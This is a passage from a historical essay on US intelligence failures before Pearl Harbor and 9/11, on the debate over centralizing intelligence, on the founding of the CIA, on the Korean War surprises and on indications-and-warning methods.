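The Commission believed that agents could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and that doing so might have derailed the plot. It was more doubtful about the chance missed in January 2000. Al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the country, and neither man was a pilot.

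### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters and to agents in New York that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. He described ten people already under investigation. He recommended that the FBI compile a list of such schools, contact them, discuss the theory with other intelligence agencies and seek access to applicants' visa information. Eleanor Hill, staff director of the congressional inquiry, traced what happened next in *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication* (2002).

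On 30 July, headquarters assigned the memo to a specialist in its Radical Fundamentalist Unit, apparently because hers was the first non-supervisory name on the list of addressees. She thought it belonged to the bin Laden unit. A specialist there agreed to handle that unit's response, discussed with colleagues whether collecting the visa information would be legal, and sent the memo to an analyst in Portland, Oregon, for information. On 7 August the two specialists closed the request. They had considered passing the memo to an analytic unit, which would have had more time for it, but decided not to. Neither unit chief saw the memo before the attacks.

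The New York agents who read the Phoenix memo already knew that associates of bin Laden had trained as pilots in the United States, and assumed that he needed them to move people and goods around Afghanistan. They probably did not know that the FBI's chief pilot in Oklahoma City had written a similar memo in 1998, or that headquarters had asked 24 field offices in 1999 to look into another group's reported plan to send aviation students. Hill found that nobody who saw the Phoenix memo knew of the earlier reports about other groups, and that the 24 offices had done little or nothing about the request.

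The Phoenix agent was more worried about a bomb on an aircraft and was not predicting suicide hijackings. The Commission did not think that acting promptly on his recommendations would have uncovered the plot. But his memo might have led the FBI to take its next case more seriously.

### The arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui

On 15 August the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a student with little knowledge of flying who was learning to "take off and land" a Boeing 747 at a Minnesota flight school. He was a French citizen who had overstayed his visa, so immigration officers were able to arrest him almost immediately. The FBI agent on the case suspected that he was planning to hijack a plane.

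FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. They doubted that they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant, so they sought one under the 1978 intelligence law, which required them to link him to a foreign power. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but officials at FBI headquarters decided that this was not enough. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was trying to get people "spun up", a Minneapolis supervisor replied that this was his aim, because he wanted to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

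Tenet heard about the Moussaoui case on 23 August, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no link to al-Qaeda, regarded it as an FBI matter and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, learned of the arrest only on 11 September. A week earlier the FBI had sent the facts to the CIA, the aviation authorities and four other agencies, but it left out the agent's belief that Moussaoui planned to hijack a plane.

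Two days after the attacks, Britain obtained intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan. The FBI also learned that Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist already cooperating with investigators, recognised him from the camps. The Commission thought either would have been enough to end the dispute over the warrant.

Hill pointed out that by late August the Phoenix memo, the Moussaoui case and the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi were all in the same section of FBI headquarters. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center was also handling two of them. Most of the papers had therefore been brought close together, but nobody had the job of considering them as a whole or comparing them with the summer's threat reports.

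### Who had the job of managing the case?

The 9/11 Commission asked the CIA who was responsible for the surveillance that began in Kuala Lumpur. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, replied that everyone involved was responsible, with officers in the field leading and headquarters supporting them. But he also gave the Counterterrorist Center the job of coordinating the whole operation. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct others, and he did not notice when the operation failed. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician to coordinate them.

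The 9/11 Commission listed this as a failure of management, alongside failures of imagination, policy and capabilities. Its *How to Do It?* (2004) described missed watchlistings and unshared information as symptoms of having no one firmly in charge across agencies.

The Counterterrorist Center was formally responsible for warning of terrorism, a duty it had taken over from the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, but most of its analysts' work concerned collecting intelligence. It had no list of indicators for an attack using aircraft, such as suspected terrorists training to fly large jets. The Center set up a branch for strategic assessments in July 2001, and the branch's chief started work on 10 September.

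Responsibility was also divided inside the Center. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, was assigned to a branch that tracked down fugitives and did no analysis. In June a source reported that he was recruiting people to go to the United States, and on 28 August a cable gave his nickname as Mukhtar. The CIA had been studying reports about an unidentified Mukhtar since April, but nobody connected them to him. Putting the CIA and the FBI under one head would not have solved this problem.

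The government had done better at the end of 1999, with the same agencies and laws. After al-Qaeda plotters were arrested in Jordan and Ressam was caught bringing explosives across the Canadian border, the FBI shared information freely, and warnings reached local police and airport managers. The Commission credited much of this to publicity and to existing anxiety about computer failures at the new year. Once the alert passed, a few offices again handled counterterrorism in secret.

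### What the Director of Central Intelligence could not order

Tenet ran the CIA, managed the Intelligence Community and served as the president's chief intelligence adviser. The Commission found that no recent director had done all three jobs well, and that managing the community usually suffered. Tenet did not control the other agencies' budgets, could not hire or fire most of their senior managers, and could not set common standards for staff and information systems. About 80% of intelligence spending went to agencies under the Defense Department, including the NSA. The attorney general appointed the head of the FBI's national security work.

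In December 1998 Tenet wrote in a memorandum on al-Qaeda, "We are at war", and asked the CIA and the rest of the intelligence community to spare no resources. His deputy for community management faxed it to the heads of the main agencies. The NSA's director thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, since the CIA was already doing all it could.

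The CIA Office of Inspector General was less willing to blame the Director's weak position. It found that Tenet had some authority to move money and staff between agencies. He had used it six times in five years to bring money to the CIA, but never to move money or staff to programmes against al-Qaeda. It held him ultimately responsible for the lack of the joint plan he had ordered. The Commission also noted that directors often failed to use the authority they had. But even a director with full control of the intelligence agencies could not have ordered airlines to search passengers or told the FBI whom to arrest.

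Clarke's position at the White House covered both foreign and domestic work, but he could only advise on budgets and coordinate guidelines that the agencies agreed on. He saw the reports the agencies circulated but had no access to their internal files, where much of the evidence on Mihdhar and Hazmi remained.

### 1941 and 2001 compared

In 1941 the main divisions were between the Army and the Navy and between Washington and Hawaii. The commanders of the people in danger were waiting for information that Washington failed to send. In 2001 the main division was between foreign and domestic work, and no commander like Kimmel or Short was waiting for information. The domestic agencies that might have acted had no plan for this kind of attack. The division between foreign and domestic work was partly deliberate, because Congress and successive attorneys general had limited domestic intelligence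 to protect Americans from abuses such as the FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr.

| What a responsible office needs | 1941 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all relevant information | Offices in Washington read the decoded messages; Kimmel and Short did not | The CIA held the travel cables and the FBI the flight-school leads; Clarke could not see either agency's internal files |
| A duty to judge it | Naval Intelligence and War Plans disputed who should judge Japan's intentions | The Counterterrorist Center had to warn of terrorism but concentrated on operations; nobody covered foreign attackers at home |
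| Power to ask for more | Kimmel asked who would keep him informed but could not demand the messages | The NSA waited for requests; the Cole investigators asked questions and got no answers |
| A route to a decision-maker | The heads of War Plans and Naval Intelligence could reach Stark | Tenet met the president daily but did not raise the Moussaoui case; the search for Mihdhar stayed below senior FBI managers |
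| Answering for failure | Kimmel and Short lost their commands within ten days; Washington had no record of who had read what | The Commission named no single person as responsible; the CIA's inspector general recommended in 2005 that an outside board review Tenet and other managers |

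## Whether divided responsibility caused the surprises

After both attacks, reformers wanted to give one body the authority to pool and judge intelligence, an approach known as centralization. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The government held enough information to warn of the attack.
2. Separate offices held that information and did not combine it.
3. A single responsible office would have put it together.
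4. Someone with the power to act would have believed the resulting warning and acted in time.

Documents can largely settle what the government knew and which offices knew it, but not what a different office would have concluded or how an admiral or a president would have responded. The argument also needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 32%.

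### Signals, noise and hindsight

Wohlstetter (1962) raised the best-known doubts about whether the information was sufficient in *Pearl Harbor*. She accepted that there were true signals of the attack, but argued that they were buried among misleading ones and that nobody at the time could tell them apart. According to the website History News Network, other warnings in 1941 concerned Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal.

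Some of this noise was accurate warning of attacks elsewhere. The Navy's war warning of 27 November named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets. Japan attacked the first two on the opening day of the war and Borneo a week later. An office that pooled all the evidence would have been more confident that war was coming, but it might also have been more confident that Japan would attack Southeast Asia rather than Pearl Harbor.

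Inquiries are especially prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was foreseeable once you know what it was. Investigators start with the attack and work backwards. They know the hijackers' names, so they search the files for those names and find each time someone failed to act. They have less reason to look for the other people who seemed equally suspicious and turned out to be harmless. Suppose an agency receives 5,000 equally alarming leads in a year, and ten of them belong to a real plot. Investigators who read only those ten will conclude that the agency repeatedly ignored clear warnings. But before the attack, each lead had only a 1 in 500 chance of belonging to a real plot, as far as an analyst could tell.

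Those numbers are invented, but the real volume was large. Clarke, the White House coordinator, told the 9/11 Commission that warnings of terrorist threats numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands. He thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have looked like one more speculative theory. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz 2024) discusses the proposition that accurate signals always precede a major intelligence failure. If that is right, finding such signals afterward does not by itself show that anyone could have used them.

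Zegart (2007), in *Spying Blind*, gives a good reply to Wohlstetter for 2001, which is that the signal was "found and then lost". She accepts that the volume of information was enormous. Each of the NSA's main listening posts intercepted about two million messages an hour, and the agency processed less than 1% of them. But analysts had already picked Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi out of that noise. The CIA considered their meeting in Kuala Lumpur important enough to put under surveillance, and it regularly updated the FBI director and the national security adviser.

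Zegart also counts eleven chances for the CIA to disrupt the plot and twelve for the FBI. She argues that the CIA's failure to take any of its eleven shows that something fundamental was broken. This is less convincing, because any count of the chances to stop a successful attack will include only chances that didn't stop it. Several of the eleven involved the same few people and cables, so they were not independent tests of the CIA. To judge its performance, one would also need to know how often it took similar chances in plots that failed.

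### How far the information was divided

The division in 1941 is hard to dispute, since Washington had the berthing messages and Hawaii did not. By 2001 the agencies had already consolidated some of their work. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center brought together officers from different agencies, and a special unit studied Osama bin Laden. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine, says this work enabled the intelligence agencies to identify his group in early 2001 as the main security threat to the United States. It therefore treats 9/11 as a strategic success for intelligence but a tactical failure.

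The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. By a rough count, six depended on agencies sharing or combining information. The other four mainly concerned work inside one agency, such as the CIA's failure to link Khalid Sheikh Mohammed to the reports about "Mukhtar". A new body above the two agencies would have helped with these four only if it had looked closely at the agencies' daily work.

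Zegart treats the division between agencies as one part of a larger failure to adapt to the end of the Cold War, along with cultures that resisted new tasks and promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to put people like Mihdhar on the watchlist. Tenet tried to make a posting to another agency a condition of promotion, but the agencies did not want to release their best people. The FBI's computers could not search its case files for the words "flight training school", and giving another office the right to see those files would not have fixed that.

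Zegart supports this argument with evidence from before the attacks, which makes the argument less vulnerable to hindsight bias. Between 1991 and 2001, twelve major unclassified studies made 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies. The government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268. The count gives minor and major proposals equal weight, and Zegart acknowledges that nobody will ever know whether the attacks could have been prevented. But the studies show that people had identified many of the weaknesses beforehand.

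### Whether one office would have recognised the danger

The 9/11 Commission put lack of imagination first among the failures it found. The Pearl Harbor committee had reached a similar verdict in 1946. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes the committee as saying that with "greater imagination and a keener awareness of the significance of intelligence", someone should have concluded that Pearl Harbor was a likely target.

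Yet people had imagined both kinds of attack. In naval war games before 1941, the side playing Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with carrier aircraft, as Copple (2024) notes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, a senior commander in Hawaii, told Navy leaders that Japan's first attack would probably be an air strike there. In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed suicide hijacking among the ways al-Qaeda might attack. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, then dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main scenario, a war in Korea.

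The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of mistake in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, where he wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). The Commission wanted agencies to make imagination routine by developing such scenarios, testing them and deciding what to do about them.

Divided work caused part of the failure of imagination. FAA analysts considered a suicide hijacking unlikely because it would give al-Qaeda no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. The Commission thought that intelligence analysts could have told the FAA more about whether al-Qaeda wanted to negotiate, but the CIA wrote no assessments of possible hijackings. The intelligence agencies' last National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism before the attacks, their formal joint judgement, dated from 1997.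 It mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. An office with a duty to judge the threat would have had to reassess it.

A single warning office might still have judged wrongly. A few months before 9/11, the man who had been the Counterterrorist Center's head of analysis until 1999 wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, since most terrorism was not catastrophic. Someone with his background would have been a natural choice to run a single terrorism warning office. Israel had a central estimator in 1973, and Egypt and Syria still surprised it. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, describes consolidation as a mixed blessing, one of several remedies that solve old problems by creating new ones.

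### Whether anyone would have acted

Betts's main objection was that the major failures were due mostly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Evidence is also ambiguous, and reforms meant to prevent failure weaken over time. He therefore concluded that reorganisation could not prevent such failures.

Leaders also have some reason to be sceptical of warnings. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. Because war is rare, anyone who dismisses every warning of it will usually be right, and reorganising intelligence agencies doesn't change that.

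Davis (2003) concluded in *Strategic Warning* that officials received and believed a strategic warning before the 2001 attacks, but that the government did not take protective measures to match. Some observers called it an "inconvenient warning" because acting on it would have meant spending money, inconveniencing the public and upsetting special interests. Davis also thought intelligence had clearly warned of a major attack inside the United States, which goes further than the Commission's finding that officials mostly expected one abroad.

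The Commission doubted that leaders had fully understood how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Before 9/11 the group and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and officials under both Clinton and Bush regarded an invasion of Afghanistan as practically inconceivable. Clarke pressed harder than most, and a week before the attacks he asked the national security adviser to imagine the day after al-Qaeda had killed "hundreds" of Americans. But he later admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented 9/11 even if the new administration had adopted it immediately.

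To find out why some attacks come as a surprise and others don't, Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared surprises with attacks that the United States anticipated or stopped. This avoids the problem of counting missed chances only in failures. Dahl paired Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942 and added several shorter cases from the Cold War and after. For terrorism, he examined the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, a failed plot against New York City in 1993, and 9/11.

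In the military cases, Dahl found that the main difficulty was persuading decision-makers to accept the intelligence. In the terrorism cases, leaders paid too little attention largely because the intelligence was contradictory or not specific enough to act on. Warnings therefore tend to work when they are specific and reach someone willing to listen. If so, better collection may help more than a new office to combine existing intelligence. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, which also compared successful and foiled plots, concluded that much of the recent intelligence reform addressed the wrong problems.

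Both conditions held at Midway. Navy codebreakers in Hawaii had learned to read part of a Japanese naval code and identified the island as the target. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, trusted his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, who had held the same post under Kimmel. Only nine days passed between Layton's forecast and the sighting of the Japanese carriers, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025). In that time Nimitz had the damaged carrier Yorktown repaired, and he assembled three carriers to meet the attack.

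It is hard to tell from this pair how much Nimitz's receptiveness mattered, because he also had much better intelligence than Kimmel and the country was already at war. But Midway shows that a warning can succeed without consolidation, since the Army and Navy still had separate intelligence services.

Jamie Sculerati, who reviewed Dahl in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, pointed out another difference between the military and terrorism cases. Military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while law enforcement officers build cases for court and often set ambiguous information aside. Dahl had no case of terrorists attacking a military target, such as the attack on the USS Cole. Such a case might have helped to separate the effect of who received the warning from the effect of who was attacking.

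Those who blame organisation can answer that it affects both of Dahl's conditions, specific warning and receptive leaders. In 2001, anyone who combined the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi with their visa records would have had a more specific warning. Leaders cannot be receptive to a warning that nobody has put together. The government as a whole never even debated whether al-Qaeda was a first-order threat, because nobody called for a new estimate. Tenet told the Commission that "warning is not good enough without the structure to put it into action," and that the government had most lacked a way to integrate foreign and domestic intelligence.

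The alert at the end of 1999 is weak evidence that attentive leaders are enough. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, held daily meetings of senior officials for a month and was convinced they had saved lives. But Zegart points out that Ahmed Ressam was caught because a customs inspector, Diana Dean, noticed him fidgeting. Her agency was not on heightened alert, and she could not recall anyone telling her to watch for terrorists. The Commission agreed that the alert in Washington had played no part in his arrest.

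### What a single responsible office could have changed

For 1941, the evidence supports the premise that information was divided, but only partly supports the premise that it was sufficient, because Washington knew enough to expect war but probably not enough to name Pearl Harbor as the target. A single office would probably have noticed Japan's unusual interest in the harbour and told Hawaii. It is much less certain that Kimmel and Short would have acted on this. Copple argues that they already had ample warning and were waiting for an unambiguous one.

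The office might have achieved more by checking what the commanders were doing. It could have followed up on Short's report that he had ordered an alert against sabotage, and asked him to reconsider. Dispersing aircraft and manning guns would have taken little effort and did not require certainty about Japan's plans. These steps would probably have saved lives and aircraft, though they would not have prevented the attack.

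In the 2001 case, the premises hold better for the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi than for the plot as a whole. The government had the two men's names, visas and some of their travel records, but no comparable description of the plan to crash airliners. The FBI analyst on loan to the CIA assembled the case in August 2001, which shows that one person could do it. An office responsible for this work could have started in January 2000, about twenty months before the attacks instead of three weeks.

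Officials could have put Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist, or looked for them, without believing that a catastrophic attack was coming. They would have needed much more conviction to change airline security or invade Afghanistan, and a single office could not have counted on persuading them. Such an office would have had a good chance of finding the two men but a much smaller chance of stopping the attacks. The Commission did think, however, that patient surveillance of the men might have led to something larger.

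## The National Security Act of 1947 and the Central Intelligence Agency

In July 1946, the Pearl Harbor committee recommended merging Army and Navy intelligence. President Harry Truman had already taken a different approach that January, setting up a small central office to combine what the departments knew while leaving their own intelligence services in place. Congress turned that office into the CIA in 1947.

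### The Central Intelligence Group

In November 1944 William Donovan, who ran the wartime Office of Strategic Services (OSS), proposed a permanent intelligence service whose director would answer only to the president. The Army and Navy opposed him, and Truman abolished the OSS in September 1945. In the contest that followed, the State Department wanted to lead a system of interdepartmental committees, while the Army and Navy wanted a central agency outside any one department. J. Edgar Hoover wanted his FBI to run a worldwide service, but Truman ruled that out.

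The secretary of state conceded in January 1946, and the plan that went to Truman closely followed one that military planners had drafted by the end of 1944. As the Navy had always wanted, the new body would have no budget of its own. The budget director, Harold Smith, objected that when three departments divide a subject among themselves, "the worst possible compromise results".

In *Harry S. Truman to the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1946), Truman told the three departments to lend staff and facilities to a Central Intelligence Group. The Group's director sat on the board that supervised it but had no vote. In July the board let the Group run espionage abroad and take on research that no department was doing adequately. But the board did not give the second director, Hoyt Vandenberg, the control he wanted over the departments' analysis.

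### What the CIA received and what the departments kept

In 1947 Truman cared most about unifying the armed services, and his aides kept the bill's intelligence section short so that it would not endanger the rest. The CIA historian Warner (2001) writes in *Central Intelligence* that members of Congress debated almost every word of the section anyway, but passed something close to the White House draft. Truman signed the National Security Act on 26 July.

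Section 102 of the Act made it the CIA's duty "to correlate and evaluate intelligence relating to the national security" and to provide for its "appropriate dissemination" within the government. These duties correspond to pooling, judging and delivering, the middle three steps of the warning chain. The CIA also had to advise the new National Security Council (NSC), where the president's senior ministers discussed foreign and defence policy, on coordinating the departments' intelligence work. It was also to provide shared services, which in practice included espionage.

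The same section said that the departments would "continue to collect, evaluate, correlate, and disseminate departmental intelligence". They kept a great deal:

- The Army kept its Intelligence Division and its codebreakers.
- The Navy kept the Office of Naval Intelligence and its own codebreakers.
- The State Department kept its Office of Intelligence Research and the reporting from its embassies.
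- The FBI kept internal security. It had to give the CIA information only if the Director of Central Intelligence asked in writing and the information was "essential to the national security".

The Director ran the CIA and was also supposed to coordinate these other agencies, but he controlled neither their budgets nor their staff. The NSC's first intelligence directive, issued in December 1947, constrained him further. Whenever he recommended a change in the agencies' work, he had to report whether each intelligence chief agreed. If the armed services disagreed among themselves, he had to take the matter to the Secretary of Defense before the NSC could consider it. Warner calls this "coordination without control". The rules defined a Director's limits more clearly than his powers, so Directors tended to be cautious.

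The CIA of 1947 came closer to passing the five-part test of a responsible office than any office of 1941, but it did not pass. It had a legal duty to evaluate intelligence from the whole government, although section 102 does not mention warning. It could reach the president through the NSC and a daily summary.

The CIA's Director could inspect the departments' intelligence only as far as the NSC recommended and the president approved, and the departments' own secretaries sat on the NSC. He could ask for more, but the agencies had to supply it only "within the limits of their capabilities". The surprises in Korea soon showed that people would blame the Director for such failures whether or not he had the means to prevent them.

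### Korea, June 1950

North Korean troops invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The CIA had about 5,000 employees at the start of that year but only three operations officers in Korea before the invasion, according to the agency's *The Korean War Controversy*. American codebreakers were not regularly collecting North Korean communications because they had too few listening positions and had given the country too low a priority, as Station HYPO's *Start of Korean War the Lack of COMINT* (2025) explains.

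CIA analysts had nevertheless given a clear strategic warning in February 1949, when the United States was withdrawing its troops from South Korea. They wrote that a withdrawal that spring "would probably in time be followed by an invasion". The State Department, Navy and Air Force agreed. The Army, which had long wanted to bring its troops home, dissented, calling an invasion possible but not probable, according to the CIA's *Baptism by Fire*, a collection of essays and documents on the war. The last troops left in June 1949.

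By the spring of 1950, analysts were giving a weaker warning than before, even though the signs of an invasion had grown stronger. By June, the CIA and South Korean sources were reporting that North Korea had moved civilians away from the border, reserved transport for military use and brought up tanks (Rose, 2001, *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950*). In an estimate of 19 June, the CIA acknowledged that the North could seize parts of the South, but called the North "a firmly controlled Soviet satellite that exercises no independent initiative".

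The analysts reasoned roughly that North Korea could not mount a successful invasion without Soviet help, and that the Soviet Union would give that help only as part of a wider war. They saw no sign in Europe that a wider war was coming, so they concluded that an invasion of the South was unlikely.

Rose blames the belief that Moscow controlled North Korea's decisions, but by Rose's own account the North Korean leader, Kim Il-sung, had gone to Moscow to discuss his plan, and Stalin had approved it. The more serious mistake was to assume that Stalin would approve an invasion only if he was ready for a general war. Pooling the departments' views would not have corrected that assumption, because the State Department and the intelligence staffs of the Army, Navy and Air Force agreed with the estimate.

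The CIA now maintains that it gave strategic warning and lacked only tactical warning. That claim is fair for 1949 but generous for June 1950. The latest estimate a week before the attack described North Korea's capabilities, and the clearest judgement that it would probably invade was by then sixteen months old.

### China's intervention that autumn

The Americans and their allies had driven the North Koreans back by October 1950 and were advancing towards China. CIA analysts had been considering whether China would intervene since July. On 8 September they wrote that China's recent accusations of border violations might be "stage-setting for an imminent overt move". But on 12 October they judged full-scale intervention "not probable in 1950", in an estimate that went to Truman before he met General MacArthur at Wake Island.

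According to Rose, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee had officially decided to intervene a week earlier, and the first Chinese armies entered Korea on 13 and 14 October. On 15 October MacArthur told Truman that there was little chance of a large intervention. Rose writes that intelligence leaders in Washington and Tokyo had not alerted either man to the crossing.

As evidence of Chinese troops in Korea accumulated, analysts found new explanations for it. By 20 October they thought the troops had come to protect hydroelectric plants on the Yalu River. On 28 October, three days after heavy fighting began, the CIA reported that only small, independent Chinese units were involved. Two days later MacArthur's intelligence chief, General Willoughby, who had judged the Pearl Harbor evidence clear in hindsight, personally interviewed 16 Chinese prisoners and dismissed them as "stragglers".

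On 24 November the CIA, the State Department and the three armed services agreed in an estimate that the evidence was "not conclusive" on whether China had committed itself to a full-scale offensive. The estimate was less alarming than the interagency committee's judgement of 15 November. Within two days some 300,000 Chinese troops were attacking.

Patton (2002), a former CIA analyst who had worked on a weekly summary of warning signs for Truman, replied to Rose's article in *A Personal Perspective*. Patton objected that readers would think everyone at the CIA had seen all this evidence. Only one unit in the CIA's main analytic office regularly received intercepted communications. Analysts elsewhere in the office could see them if they had clearance, but could not refer to them in published work. Patton's team belonged to that unit, yet it rarely saw the CIA's formal estimates. The team made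 only three copies of its summary, for the president, the Director and its own files.

Three years after the Act, the agency that Congress had created to pool intelligence was not fully pooling it internally. This probably made the analysts' work worse, but it does not explain the October estimate. The estimate mentioned the troop movements towards Korea and the threats by the Chinese foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, but still found "no convincing indications" that China would intervene on a large scale.

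### What Walter Bedell Smith changed

Truman replaced the Director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, after the June invasion, though Hillenkoetter had said in May that he wanted to retire. Hillenkoetter was blamed for the surprise, yet neither he nor any other senior CIA official attended the NSC meetings where the response to the invasion was decided. His successor was Lieutenant General Walter Bedell Smith, who had been Eisenhower's chief of staff in the Second World War. Smith took office on 7 October, five days before the mistaken estimate on China.

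At his first meeting with the departments' intelligence chiefs, on 20 October, Smith told them that the CIA was primarily responsible for preventing another surprise like Pearl Harbor or Korea, according to the CIA's essays on the war. On 13 November he opened the Office of National Estimates under William Langer, who had led the research branch of the OSS. Smith had imagined an office of 1,000 people, but Langer persuaded him to limit it to 50.

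The Office listed the questions on which policymakers would need current judgements. Its analysts could go directly to other agencies for information and drafted an estimate from what they gathered. A board of senior members reviewed the draft and worked through it with the departments. The departments' intelligence chiefs then reviewed the estimate as a committee before it went to policymakers.

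Smith also set up a 24-hour watch for urgent news, and in 1952 he brought the CIA's analytic offices together under one deputy director. These changes made particular people responsible for producing joint judgements and gave them easier access to the evidence. They did not give Smith control over the other agencies' money or staff, and they could not guarantee a correct answer. All the main agencies had agreed to the estimate of 24 November, although it came eleven days after the Office opened, too soon to be a fair test of the new procedures.

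### A response to Pearl Harbor or a bargain among departments?

Truman later explained the CIA as a response to Pearl Harbor, writing in his memoirs that the attack would have been harder, if not impossible, had the government coordinated its information. The article *Truman on CIA* says writers long accepted his version because they lacked other first-hand accounts. Congressional debates provide better evidence of the link. *The Origins of the CIA*, an essay on the debates of 1945 to 1947, finds that members repeatedly brought up Pearl Harbor in the hearings and on the floor in July 1947.

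Zegart argues instead in *Flawed by Design* that the Navy, War, State and Justice departments fought to protect their own intelligence services, and that the CIA therefore began without the legal authority to do its job. In her view, most of the politicians and officials involved did not consider the broad national interest.

The chronology supports much of this account. The military plan that Truman largely adopted predated the Pearl Harbor committee's report by a year and a half, and Congress did not carry out the one merger the committee had asked for. The FBI's part shows how the bargaining worked. In January 1946 one of its assistant directors, D. M. Ladd, complained that a draft of Truman's directive would allow the new body to investigate inside the United States. A Justice Department lawyer assured him that nobody intended this. Ladd answered that other people might one day interpret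 the words, and the lawyer rewrote the paragraph.

But not every limit on the CIA came from departments protecting their own power. The fear of an American Gestapo, which Truman shared, was a principled reason to deny the CIA police powers, though it does little to explain why the Army and the Navy each needed to keep an intelligence service.

The two histories are compatible because they mostly explain different things. Pearl Harbor helps explain why Congress wanted a central agency, and the bargaining explains why its Director was so weak. Zegart herself accepts the first point in the Hoover Institution's *Pearl Harbor and US Intelligence*, where she describes how the failures of 1941 inspired a fundamental restructuring of American intelligence.

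Accounts also differ on how much the weak start mattered. Zegart argues that the CIA's analytic branch never recovered from it. The American Interest's *Don't Retire the National Security Act* (2017) defends the institutions of 1947 as remarkably adaptable. Smith, for example, rebuilt the CIA's analysis without a new law.

Later presidents had less success extending the Director's authority beyond the CIA. Eisenhower and Nixon told their Directors to lead the other agencies more firmly. In 1978 Carter gave the Director "full and exclusive responsibility" for approving the national intelligence budget, but Reagan weakened that authority less than four years later. According to Warner, the Cabinet officials who oversaw the other agencies saw no reason throughout the Cold War to give up power to the Director.

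## Indications-and-warning systems and the offices that ran them

Warning of an attack was only one of the CIA's duties in its early years. In about 1948, the year the Soviet Union began its blockade of West Berlin, American intelligence agencies started listing the steps that a hostile country would probably take before going to war. An indications-and-warning system sets out such indicators in advance, watches for them and reports changes. The United States gave responsibility for its national system to a committee in 1950, to a small staff in 1975 and to a single senior official in 1978. The official's post lasted until 2011.

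### How the method works

Grabo, who worked for the committee throughout its existence, explains the method in detail. Analysts begin by imagining how an adversary would prepare for war. Any country has to supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order to attack. The analysts then add what they know about the particular country's military doctrine and how it behaved in its latest real crisis. Such crises are rare but provide valuable evidence. After watching the Soviet Union and its allies prepare to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968, American analysts made a number of changes to their lists.

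Next, the analysts break each preparation into events that somebody could observe. "Mobilization of manpower" is too broad to look for, so a list might have a dozen entries for particular actions during a call-up. Grabo uses "indicator" for a step that analysts expect and "indication" for evidence that the step is happening.

Grabo writes that the list, which was meant to guide intelligence collectors, was in practice one more document for them to keep in the safe, and that some never received it. When a crisis began, collectors needed exact instructions on what to look for in their own area, and fewer routine requests.

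As reports arrive, an analyst enters anything unusual in a chronology, under the date it happened rather than the date it was reported. The analyst can then see that several preparations began at about the same time, even if news of them arrived months apart. Grabo considered this the most useful technique, and thought few analysts used it because it took so long.

Analysts also need to know what is normal, which changes over time. Euan Davis, in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, gives the example of Soviet warships in the Mediterranean. Before the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet Union did not keep a surface squadron there all year. Soon afterwards it did, so the squadron's presence no longer suggested anything unusual.

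The analysts must then judge what the evidence means as a whole, and Grabo insisted that nobody had ever produced a warning by ticking items off a list. Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the steps on a long list, and collectors see only some of those. A blank entry may mean that the adversary has not taken the step, or that nobody could have seen it. A report of "no troop movements" is of little use unless the analyst knows which parts of the country the collector checked.

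Grabo suggested five questions to help with this judgement:

- Are the adversary's leaders determined to achieve their aim?
- Could military force achieve it, at least in part?
- Do they have enough force to succeed, or are they building it up?
- Have they run out of reasonable alternatives?
- Is the risk tolerable to them?

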